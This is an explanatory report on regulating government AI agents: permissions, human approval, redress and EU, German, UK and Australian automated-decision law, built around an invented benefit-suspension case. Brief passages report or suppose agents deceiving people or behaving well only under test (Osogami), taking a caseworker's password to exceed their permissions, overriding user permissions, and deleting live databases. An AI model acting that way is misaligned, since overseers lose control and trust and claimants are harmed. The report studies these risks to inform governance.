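# Governing what government AI systems may do: permissions, human approval and redress

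## What it means for a government AI system to act

Public bodies decide millions of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, who may open a restaurant and who owes tax. Computers have long stored the files and done the calculations. In the last few years, officials have also begun to use generative AI, which writes text in response to a request, and some governments are now connecting it to the systems that hold their records. The result is an AI agent, which is an AI model that can use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal and change things outside itself.

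An AI agent in a benefit office might read a claimant's file, write to her for payslips and stop her payment. She would never notice it reading her file, but she could lose her flat if it stopped her payment. An office that wants to use such an agent therefore has to decide which steps it may take and which of those an official must approve first. The office also has to offer redress, meaning any way for a person to have a decision explained, reconsidered or reversed, or to receive compensation.

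### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, now usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out its role and the rules it should follow. Memory keeps material from earlier steps that the model would otherwise lose. Tools are functions in other software, such as a database search or an email program, that the model can call. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance, describes the same four parts and the controls around them.

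When a model calls a tool, it produces a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and the details to fill in, such as a case number and a date. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, picks out this text, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces its next request. It never accesses a database directly. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle of requests and results as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and treats it as the defining feature of an agent.

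A model can produce almost the same few words whether it is writing about suspending a payment or carrying out the suspension. If an official reads "this payment should stop" on her screen, the record stays the same until she acts. But a harness with a payment tool changes the record when it receives the equivalent request, and the claimant finds out when the payment doesn't arrive on the day it is due.

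In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they do. Perception tools fetch and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tools, and software development accounts for about 90% of them. The figure is therefore better evidence about programmers than about civil servants, but it shows that agents in general have shifted towards taking action.

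A system's tools also determine how much damage a mistake can do. Agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and Stein traces these accidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions. If the same models had been limited to reasoning tools, they could only have given bad advice. A government official may still follow bad advice and cause harm, but at least one person will have had a chance to stop it first.

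### An invented benefit case

The case that follows is invented; no such office or claimant exists.

A benefit office pays income support to people with low earnings. Claimants report their wages each month, and employers separately send wage figures to the tax authority. The office's AI agent compares the two. For March, a woman who cleans offices part-time has reported 800 euros, but the tax data show 1,600. She may have concealed half her pay, or her employer may have paid February's wages late, so that the March figure covers two months. Both explanations fit the figures, and the agent can respond in eight ways.

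| Action | Read or write | Can the office reverse it? | Adverse to the claimant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Read | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Request documents | Write | Yes, by withdrawing the request | No, though a missed deadline may lead to something that is |
| Summarise the reply | Read, until the summary enters the file | Yes | No |
| Send a letter | Write | No; the office can only send a correction | Not by itself |
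| Change a payment | Write | Yes, with a later adjustment | Yes, if the payment goes down |
| Suspend a payment | Write | The entry, yes; the consequences, often not | Yes |
| Raise a debt | Write | The entry, yes; the consequences, often not | Yes |
| Refer for prosecution | Write | Barely; the prosecutor now has the case | Yes |

A "read" action changes no record and affects no one outside the office. A "write" action changes a record or reaches someone outside the office. An adverse action takes something from a person or refuses them something, such as by suspending a benefit or sending a debt notice. A referral for prosecution fits this definition less neatly because it takes nothing immediately, but it counts as adverse because it exposes the claimant to a criminal case.

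Reversibility is the most ambiguous column. An official can lift a suspension with one entry and pay the arrears the same afternoon, but if the claimant missed her rent in the meantime, this doesn't undo the missed payment. Software engineers tend to call an action reversible if the record can be restored, while a claimant will be thinking of the effects on her life. For the last three actions in the table, restoring the record is not the same as undoing those effects.

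The rows that look harmless also deserve some suspicion. Suppose the claimant replies that her employer paid her late, and the agent summarises this as "confirming additional income in March". The summary doesn't change any payment, but whoever handles the later steps, whether the agent or a hurried official, will probably work from it without opening the letter.

### Action space and autonomy

The eight actions make up the agent's action space, the full set of actions it is permitted and equipped to take. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to use those actions. People often call an agent "powerful" without distinguishing the two, which leaves it unclear whether the agent can do a great deal or merely does what it can without asking.

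If the benefit agent could take all eight actions, including criminal referral, but needed an official's agreement before each one, it would have a large action space and hardly any autonomy. Another version might work through 40,000 files overnight, choosing which to open and which mismatches to follow up. If it could only read files and leave a list for the morning, it would have a lot of autonomy but a tiny action space.

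Action space and autonomy also come from different parts of the design. Tools fix the action space, in Stein's account, whereas autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system. Developers can set the same coding agent to check with its user or to finish a long run of steps from one request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, and notes that an agent with many tools may still stop to consult its user. A better model therefore does not automatically bring more autonomy, because someone in the office or at its supplier chooses the setting.

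Definitions of an agent's action space differ slightly. Stein looks only at tools, while the glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also counts the permissions on those tools and the systems the agent can reach. The wider definition is more useful for a public office, because the same payment tool can be subject to very strict or very loose rules.

### What is possible, permitted and approved

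The payment tool in the benefit office can write any amount, including zero, into any claimant's record. This technical capability does not determine how the agent should use the tool.

A permission is a rule that allows a specific action on a specific object under stated conditions. The office might permit its agent to lower a payment by up to 50 euros a month, in files that a caseworker has assigned to it, once the claimant has confirmed the new earnings in writing. An approval is narrower, because it is one person's agreement to one action. For example, a caseworker opens the cleaner's file, looks at the evidence and agrees to suspend her payment from 1 May. An approval point is the place in the workflow where the system must stop until a named person approves or refuses the next action.

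Zhou and Zhang (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the technical research. They write that "tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed". In their terms, "authority" is everything a person or program may access and do, and a "grant" is the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task. An approval permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

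One of these is easily mistaken for the next. For example, a supplier installs a payment tool so that the agent can correct small amounts, and the agent uses it to suspend payments. Or the office's rules permit suspensions after approval, and a manager treats the rule itself as the approval, so nobody looks at the cleaner's payslips. A caseworker's approval also doesn't make a suspension lawful if the law forbids it.

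Agents make this harder than older software did because they choose their own steps. Suppose the benefit agent writes to the cleaner's employer to ask about the March wages. The employer replies that February's pay went out late, which explains the mismatch, and the office closes the case with the right answer. But the agent has told an employer that one of its staff claims benefits. Its permission covered letters to the claimant, but its letter tool could send to any address. Zhou and Zhang argue that finishing a task correctly does not show that an agent stayed within its authority, since different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions.

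An approval can also be out of date by the time the system acts on it. The caseworker agrees to the suspension on Monday, the payslips arrive on Tuesday, and the system carries out the suspension on Wednesday night. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with a queued message whose recipient has changed or whose approval has been withdrawn. Checking only when the agent makes its request would miss these changes.

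Permissions and approvals apply before a system acts, and redress comes afterward. For the cleaner, redress would start with learning that the tax figure caused the suspension. She would then need an official to check her payslips and restore the payment with arrears, and perhaps to cover the fee her landlord charged for late rent. Few governments have set up redress specifically for AI. In a survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 8 of 36 member countries reported feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens. Ordinary rights of appeal also exist, so people in the other 28 may still have a remedy.

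### What public bodies are using

Most of the AI that governments have put into use so far produces text. In a survey by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, 35 of the 36 governments that answered used AI. Generative AI was largely confined to lower-risk jobs. 20 countries used it to support staff with tasks such as drafting and search, and 15 used it to generate reports or summaries. The United States and Germany did not take part. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and the technology changes quickly, so the survey probably understates what government offices do with AI now.

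Newer services are close to the line between giving information and acting. In September 2026, the US government opened America.gov, a portal that answers questions about benefits, fees and deadlines from more than 29,000 official sources. It uses Google's Gemini models, according to the company's announcement, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026). At launch, the portal only gives information. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that forms, applications and renewals are due from 2027. An error in the portal's output could then end up in someone's application.

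Estonia's Bürokratt links AI assistants across more than 18 public bodies, so that a citizen can state a need once and the system finds the relevant steps and services. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) presents it as an early glimpse of agents in government. The paper imagines a next stage in which an agent handling a business licence renewal retrieves registry data, reviews inspection records, spots inconsistencies and passes on the cases that need human judgment. Up to that handover, the agent only reads and checks information. The bank does not specify whether a person or the system would then renew the licence in an easy case.

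The state of Missouri and the US health department are among the agencies testing a Google service for government work. Google aims to cut manual work and leave consequential decisions to agency employees, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies*, from October 2026. The protection this gives depends on which decisions count as consequential. In the benefit case, a request for documents with a short deadline might not count.

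Plans go well beyond this. In *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, a World Economic Forum article, Ommundsen (2026) imagines someone applying for housing benefit on a Sunday evening and being approved by Monday morning, without any government employee logging in. The framework behind the article rates 70 government functions by the value agents could add and the difficulty of using them responsibly. Half are rated as having high or medium readiness, and the strongest candidates include managing appointments, validating documents and giving public information. None of these is an adverse action, and Ommundsen's example is an approval, which is different from refusing someone's application overnight without any employee involved.

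The United Arab Emirates has set the most ambitious target. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that the country's Cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents in November 2026, and that the government wants them to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. "Transform" could mean almost anything from summarising files to deciding claims, so the target gives little idea of which actions the government has in mind for them.

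Staffing pushes in the same direction. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he wants agents to do the work and report back, but with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. Rojas is in effect proposing a lot of autonomy inside a small action space. In the benefit office, that would mean letting the agent read and compare files all night but removing its access to the payment tool.

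## Why rules for the model do not settle what it may do

If the benefit office takes the payment tool away from its agent, the agent can no longer stop the cleaner's income support and leave her without rent money. The model inside the agent has not changed, so an inspector who examined only the model could not tell whether the agent was still able to do this.

The model harms the cleaner when it suspends her payment, which it can do only if the office gives it the tools. A rule that covers only the model, such as a duty on its developer to test it for dangerous knowledge, leaves the office free to give it those tools and put her at risk, which is a reason to regulate actions.

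Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, describes the relation between a model and its surroundings more formally. The paper is about agents that trade and sign contracts, but the scheme also fits a public office. The theoretical action space contains everything the model is capable of. The practicable space contains what its tools and the systems at the other end make feasible, and the authorised space contains what the rules allow. The actual space is what the agent tends to do. Donnat relates them like this:

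actual ⊆ (practicable ∩ authorised) ⊆ theoretical

Under the formula, the agent does only what is both feasible and allowed, and the model must be capable of all of it. Suspending a payment is in the benefit agent's theoretical space as soon as the model can write a valid tool request, but it becomes practicable only when someone connects the payment tool. The formula describes an obedient agent, and Donnat adds that real agents can act outside their rules. The claimant is then protected only from actions that aren't feasible.

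Access can also grow while the model stays the same, and a rule about the model would not apply to such changes. Donnat imagines a trading agent that can reason about derivatives but can only buy and sell shares. Its managers lift its trading limits and connect it to derivatives platforms. Later, the law and the clearing houses that settle such trades begin to accept commitments made directly by agents. Each change looks routine, but the agent can now bind the firm to risky contracts faster than anyone can check them. Similarly, the benefit office might let its system record small debts, and a year later a tax authority program might start collecting recorded debts straight from wages.

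The claim that the office chooses the tools is probably the weakest step in this argument. Suppliers often deliver an agent with its tools already connected, and the office may barely know what they are. IMDA still holds the organisation that uses the agent accountable. It advises the organisation to check whether the product offers enough control, such as logs of every tool call, and if it doesn't, to look elsewhere or use the agent for less. So the office does choose the tools, but sometimes only when it signs the contract, before any caseworker has seen the agent.

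### What tests of a model can show

A better model would misread the March wage figures less often. To try to prove that their model is good enough, developers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. If a benchmark showed that a model could follow official procedure, an office might reasonably buy a model that had passed it and worry less about the model's tools.

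Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for such a benchmark and found none. They drew six criteria from research on public administration and automation. The tasks should be realistic, depend on one another as the steps of a real process do, and come from the public sector or work under the same legal demands. The results should include an overall score, the cost of running the system, and a measure of fairness between groups of people.

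The researchers collected 1,312 papers and used a language model to sort them, with definitions refined against 54 papers labelled by hand. Of the 1,312 papers, 518 presented a benchmark for agents. Of these, 308 had realistic tasks, 94 of the 308 also tested a connected process, and eight of the 94 concerned public-sector work. None of the eight met the requirement to report both cost and fairness. They covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so a benefit office could learn little from them about its own work.

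The language model's sorting was rough in places. On whether the tasks formed a process, its agreement with the researchers was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It accepted too many papers on this criterion, so 94 is probably too high. But it accepted only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the researchers accepted 24%, so it may have missed some that belonged with the eight. The main result still holds, because only one of the 518 papers, on any subject, reported both cost and fairness. The study covers only published research, so it wouldn't include a supplier's private tests.

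Even a perfect public-sector benchmark would not establish how much harm a model's errors could do. If it showed that a model reads wage records correctly in 99 cases out of 100, whether the hundredth claimant receives a puzzling letter or loses her income would still depend on the tools the model can use.

### Capabilities that are dangerous anyway

Some things a model can do are dangerous whatever a benefit office permits. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent for espionage. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) recounts that the system looked for weaknesses, collected login details and extracted data with little human intervention. No public office's list of permissions would have made a difference, because the attackers chose the tools.

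A capable model could also be a danger inside the office that uses it. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) warns that advanced agents might deceive people, or recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If an agent can get hold of a caseworker's password, the permissions on its own account no longer limit what it can do.

Anyone who wants to regulate actions has to concede that rules for models are necessary to prevent harms that depend on a dangerous ability. A developer can test whether a model is able to break into computers before releasing it, but a benefit office can't. However, an agent needs no dangerous ability to suspend the cleaner's payment wrongly, because misreading a date is enough. Rules for models do very little about that kind of harm.

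### Agents that use a whole computer

The table of eight actions assumes that the agent has a few separate tools. Some agents instead operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser. Its actions are hard to regulate because nobody can list them all. Several experts whom Mohanty interviewed worried about agents in "unbounded territory", and Mohanty adds that an agent may override the permissions a user has set in a particular app.

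Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for use if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can make sure the individual actions are safe. This restriction isn't very drastic for a public office, since it can usually buy an agent with separate tools instead.

An office that does want a computer-using agent can limit the account the agent logs in with. If the agent used a caseworker's login, it could take all eight actions and also read the caseworker's email. A separate account might let it see the wage records but not suspend payments. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity and that nobody be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

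Accounts control permissions only coarsely, though. IMDA acknowledges that current systems usually grant fixed rights, while agents need permissions that vary with the task and the risk. An account can easily block all payment changes, but it is harder to set one up to allow only cuts of up to 50 euros, and only after the claimant has confirmed her earnings. So the objection does rule out some agents for adverse actions, at least until the software that enforces permissions improves.

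### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the office has removed its agent's payment tool, and the agent asks the cleaner for payslips within seven days. The letter goes to an old address. A week later, the agent notes in her file that no reply has come and marks her as not cooperating. An older program stops payments to anyone with that mark, so the agent has taken away her income using only actions that looked harmless.

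Long chains of steps also give errors more chances to occur. An industry leader told Mohanty to think of the damage as the probability of an error multiplied by the number of steps, which gives 20% for 20 steps with a 1% chance of error at each. If the errors are independent, the exact chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. They often won't be independent, because an agent that has misread the wage data will probably build its later steps on the same mistake.

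For this reason, Osogami proposes regulating whole sequences of actions. The paper addresses human extinction and comparable catastrophes rather than benefit errors, but its method is general. Designers first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. They then count how many actions the agent takes in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator allows the agent to take T actions before it has to consult a person. The limit can rise as evidence accumulates.

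Counting actions is practical because it is easy to record what an agent does, while nobody can observe the whole state of the world in which it operates. Osogami would count mainly actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other systems, and would leave out its internal reasoning. Where several agents work together, the count would cover their combined actions. Developers or the organisations using an agent would send the regulator a list of its permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

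The length of a sequence of actions is a crude measure of its risk, as Osogami accepts. An agent can read 40,000 files without directly harming anyone, but it can harm someone in two actions by reading one file and suspending one payment. Inferring that sequences of T actions are safe because sequences of T − 1 were safe is also unreliable in an office like this one. The agent's letter and its note about the missing reply did no harm, but its next entry cut off the cleaner's income, so good evidence about sequences of two actions would have been misleading about sequences of three.

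The objection still affects which permissions are sensible. Before the office lets its agent mark a claimant as not cooperating, it has to find out what that mark triggers elsewhere. It could also limit how many entries the agent may make in one person's file before an official reads the file from the beginning, though the official might still miss a mistake made several steps earlier.

### The law that already governs officials

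A lawyer might say that all this is unnecessary. Administrative law, which controls what public authorities do, already applies to the suspension of a benefit. If the office had no grounds to suspend the payment, the suspension is unlawful whether a caseworker or an agent carried it out.

This is largely right, and it supports the case for regulating actions, since administrative law also governs the act, not the tool used. Administrative law already contains most of the rules needed. For example, it already requires the office to have evidence before it stops someone's income.

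But someone has to turn a legal rule into permissions before an agent starts work, whereas a caseworker who knows the rule can apply it to an unusual case when it comes up. Courts also tend to rule late. By the time a judge has found the suspension unlawful, the cleaner may have lost her flat, and the agent may have treated thousands of other people the same way.

Legal decisions also correspond poorly to an agent's steps. Rystrøm and colleagues note that agents make many small discretionary choices about which information to include and how to present it. Describing the cleaner's late wages as "additional income" in the summary was one such choice. The researchers add that studies of past failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's automated fraud system for unemployment insurance, often criticise focusing on the decision itself and neglecting the steps before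 and after it. An office that applies safeguards only to the final decision may repeat that mistake.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA has gone further than most in basing its guidance on what agents do. It published its framework for agents in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. The January version defines risk by how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. What an agent can do and how easily its actions can be reversed affect how bad the result would be. Autonomy affects the likelihood, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure.

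An office can separately reduce how often an agent makes mistakes and how much damage they do. A benefit agent that can only read files does less damage when it makes a mistake, and requiring it to follow a fixed procedure for comparing wages should make mistakes rarer. IMDA recommends giving an agent the minimum tools and data for its task, writing procedures for it to follow, and preparing a way to take it offline.

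It also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when the agent does something unusual. Its examples of irreversible actions are deleting data permanently, sending communications and making payments. These suit a company, which loses money when it makes a payment by mistake. In a benefit office, the worse mistake is usually failing to pay. Suspending a benefit would probably still count as high-stakes, but an office that copied the examples into its software could end up requiring approval for every payment and for no suspensions.

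Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, and an office that ignores it faces no penalty under it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), presents the framework as guidance to organisations and emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and has separate rules for models and for uses. Companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them. They have further duties for models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami criticises such thresholds because much of an agent's ability now comes from computation done after training, while the agent works on a task. The Act's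 duties for models fall on the company that provides the model and don't determine whether a benefit office may connect it to a payment system.

The rules for high-risk uses come much closer to the cleaner's case. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Some of these actions are adverse, but the Act lists them to identify high-risk systems, and an office may still use a listed system to revoke benefits if it meets the requirements.

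There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. It does not cover systems that profile people, and an automated assessment of someone's earnings probably counts as profiling. A supplier therefore probably could not use the exception by describing the comparison of wage figures as preparatory work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they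 use a high-risk system, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act.

Neither article requires a person to approve each suspension in advance. One supervisor watching an agent work through thousands of files might satisfy the wording if she had a stop button and could really intervene. The Act's right to an explanation helps only after a decision, so it is no substitute for advance approval.

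Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text.

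| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to promote staff knowledge of AI | Applies to the office now |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Applies to the model's provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force | Relevant if the office uses a chatbot |
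| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III uses, including human oversight | Applies to a new benefit agent |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Applies to an older agent, even an unchanged one |

Under the last two rows, if the office starts using its agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes the agent's design, it has until August 2030 to comply. A significant change would bring the deadline forward. Connecting a payment tool to an agent that could previously only read files looks like such a change, but the regulation's explanation of the grace period refers to a system's design and doesn't mention tools.

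The July amendments also softened the duty on staff knowledge, so organisations must now take measures to support it but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. In December 2026, EU law already regulates the company behind the benefit agent's model, but the Act's main duties for the office that connects the payment tool are at least a year away. Until then, the limits on what the office may let its agent do to the cleaner come mostly from older law on data protection and public administration.

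## Which government decisions the law lets a machine make

Older law already determines whether the benefit office may let its agent suspend the cleaner's payment. Unlike a private company, which may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, a public office needs a legal power before it can take something from a person. If it suspends a payment without that power, a court can set the suspension aside, even if the claimant was hiding her wages.

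### Why an official's power does not pass to software

Statutes usually give a power to a minister or the head of an agency, who can't read every file, so officials act in their name. English courts accepted this arrangement in the *Carltona* case of 1943 because the minister answers to Parliament for what civil servants do. Courts could perhaps extend this reasoning to a program, but an office that relied on it would risk having every decision the program made ruled invalid. Parliaments have often removed the doubt by authorising computers to make decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

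Without a provision like this, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In 2014, an Australian tax officer entered some details into a template, and the software produced a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that the office would accept a lump sum that included interest. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018, the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter had not waived the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as the way offices make decisions changed.

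The case matters to claimants as well as offices, because if the benefit agent wrote to the cleaner that her March wages were in order, the office might later deny having made any decision.

### The EU's ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's income support has such an effect. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so an office has to obey it even if the claimant never objects.

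There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. The benefit office has no contract with the cleaner, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent, so the office needs a law that authorises the automated decision. If the decision uses health data, as many benefit decisions do, the conditions are stricter.

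When an organisation relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For decisions under a statute, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the legislature, but the Court has treated the same three rights as the minimum. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, keeping contract, consent and statute as the grounds.

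An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The Court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't have explained it.

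Suppose the tax authority scored every benefit claimant for the likelihood of concealed income, and the benefit office suspended payments to nearly everyone with a high score. Article 22 would still cover the score even if a caseworker signed each suspension. The ruling is less helpful where caseworkers overrule the score more often, because it concerned banks that almost always refused a loan when the applicant's SCHUFA score was poor. The Court didn't say whether Article 22 would apply if caseworkers decided, for instance, not to suspend payments to a third of the claimants with high scores.

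### Germany's line at discretion

Germany applies a second test on top of the GDPR's. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a binding decision in an individual case only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice about what to do once the law's conditions are met, as when an office "may" suspend a payment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met, in areas, such as examination grading, where courts largely defer to the official.

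A rule based on discretion has the advantage that a lawyer can often apply it by reading the statute. But whether an official has discretion is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the benefit law requires the office to stop payment for any month in which a claimant earned more than 1,500 euros, which leaves the office no discretion. An agent that saw 1,600 euros in the tax data and stopped a cleaner's payment would still be wrong if she had earned half the money in another month. A rule about discretion doesn't address this kind of factual mistake.

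German benefit offices work under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. Two conflicting wage figures are probably enough reason to involve an official. This protects the cleaner better than a rule that bars full automation only for discretionary decisions.

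### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by automated means alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something close to the old ban still applies to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

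These safeguards mostly apply after the decision. The cleaner's payment could stop first, and an official would look at her payslips once she asked. For benefits, the reform changes less than it seems to, because the 1998 Act had already authorised computers to make decisions. The new articles regulate the use of personal data and don't replace that authority, so an office still needs a legal power to suspend the payment.

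Under the British rules, a decision is automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The table compares how the three rules apply to different ways of suspending the cleaner's payment. It assumes that the file contains no health data and that section 35a applies to benefits.

| How the payment stops | GDPR Article 22 | Germany's section 35a | UK Articles 22A–22D |
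|---|---|---|---|
| The law fixes an earnings limit and the agent applies it | Allowed if a statute authorises it with safeguards | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Allowed with safeguards |
| The law says the office "may" suspend, and the agent chooses | Allowed if a statute authorises it with safeguards | Forbidden | Allowed with safeguards |
| The agent recommends and a caseworker almost always agrees | Probably an automated decision, after SCHUFA | Not fully automated, so the section doesn't apply | Depends on whether the caseworker's part is meaningful |

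### Australia's statute-by-statute approach

Australia has no general rule of this kind. Parliament has authorised automation one statute at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation with such provisions. One provision, added to social security law in 2001, simply allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Newer provisions tend to include safeguards. Parliament has added more since the count, including one for health provider numbers in a 2025 Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

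The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated in March, explains how officials should ask for another such provision. It comes from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills. The note requires express legislative authority for any system that will itself make an administrative decision under legislation. The bill must also name, by position or title, a person who is ultimately responsible for the decision. Officials should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a power to automate judgements, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. The note isn't legally binding, but Senate committees look for the same things when they examine a bill.

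Whether a machine needs statutory authority depends largely on what counts as making a decision. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australian courts generally mean a final and operative decision, not a conclusion reached along the way. An agent that only recommended suspending the cleaner's payment might therefore need no statutory authority, even if caseworkers accepted every recommendation. The EU court took the opposite approach to SCHUFA's scores. The department concedes that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as a final decision.

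In Australia's aged care system, human assessors visit older people and enter information about them, and a program then sets their level of funding. The assessors could not override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The tool had put some people on a lower level of support even though their health had got worse.

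### The disability insurance law

Parliament has so far gone furthest in authorising automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, and the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026) explained it to the public a week later. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). Under the timetable in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the automation provisions started on 27 August. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no change to those provisions among the Senate's last amendments.

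Under the new law, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme can arrange in writing for a computer program to act under particular sections of the Act. The initial list has four sections, covering claims, payments, maximum prices and the grouping of a person's supports. A program might, for example, reject a claim that arrives late or would take a participant over budget. The agency processes about 660,000 claims a day. The minister can add sections through a legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can disallow. Decisions about whether applicants meet the age and residence requirements are already being considered for addition.

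Unlike Germany's section 35a, the law expressly covers judgement. It allows a program to make an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is in order. The chief executive must first publish a standard operating procedure that lists circumstances in which the answer must always be the same. Those circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and cases that don't fit them go to a person. In the memorandum's example, a program could approve a cheap item of assistive equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan.

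So the law automates less discretion than its wording suggests, because the chief executive exercises the judgement once, when writing the rule, and the program then applies it. The word "always" causes a problem, though. If the benefit office had a similar law, its procedure might suspend payment whenever the tax data show twice the reported wages and no payslips arrive within 14 days. Both conditions are objective, but a claimant who spent those two weeks in hospital would meet them, and nothing in the rule would send her case to a person.

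The boundary may also move as software improves. An older program could check a date or an amount, but an agent with a language model can read an employer's letter and report that February's wages were paid late. A future chief executive might decide that this too is an objective circumstance. The memorandum describes the procedure as a decision tree, which suggests its drafters had simple rules in mind, but the law refers only to a "computer program".

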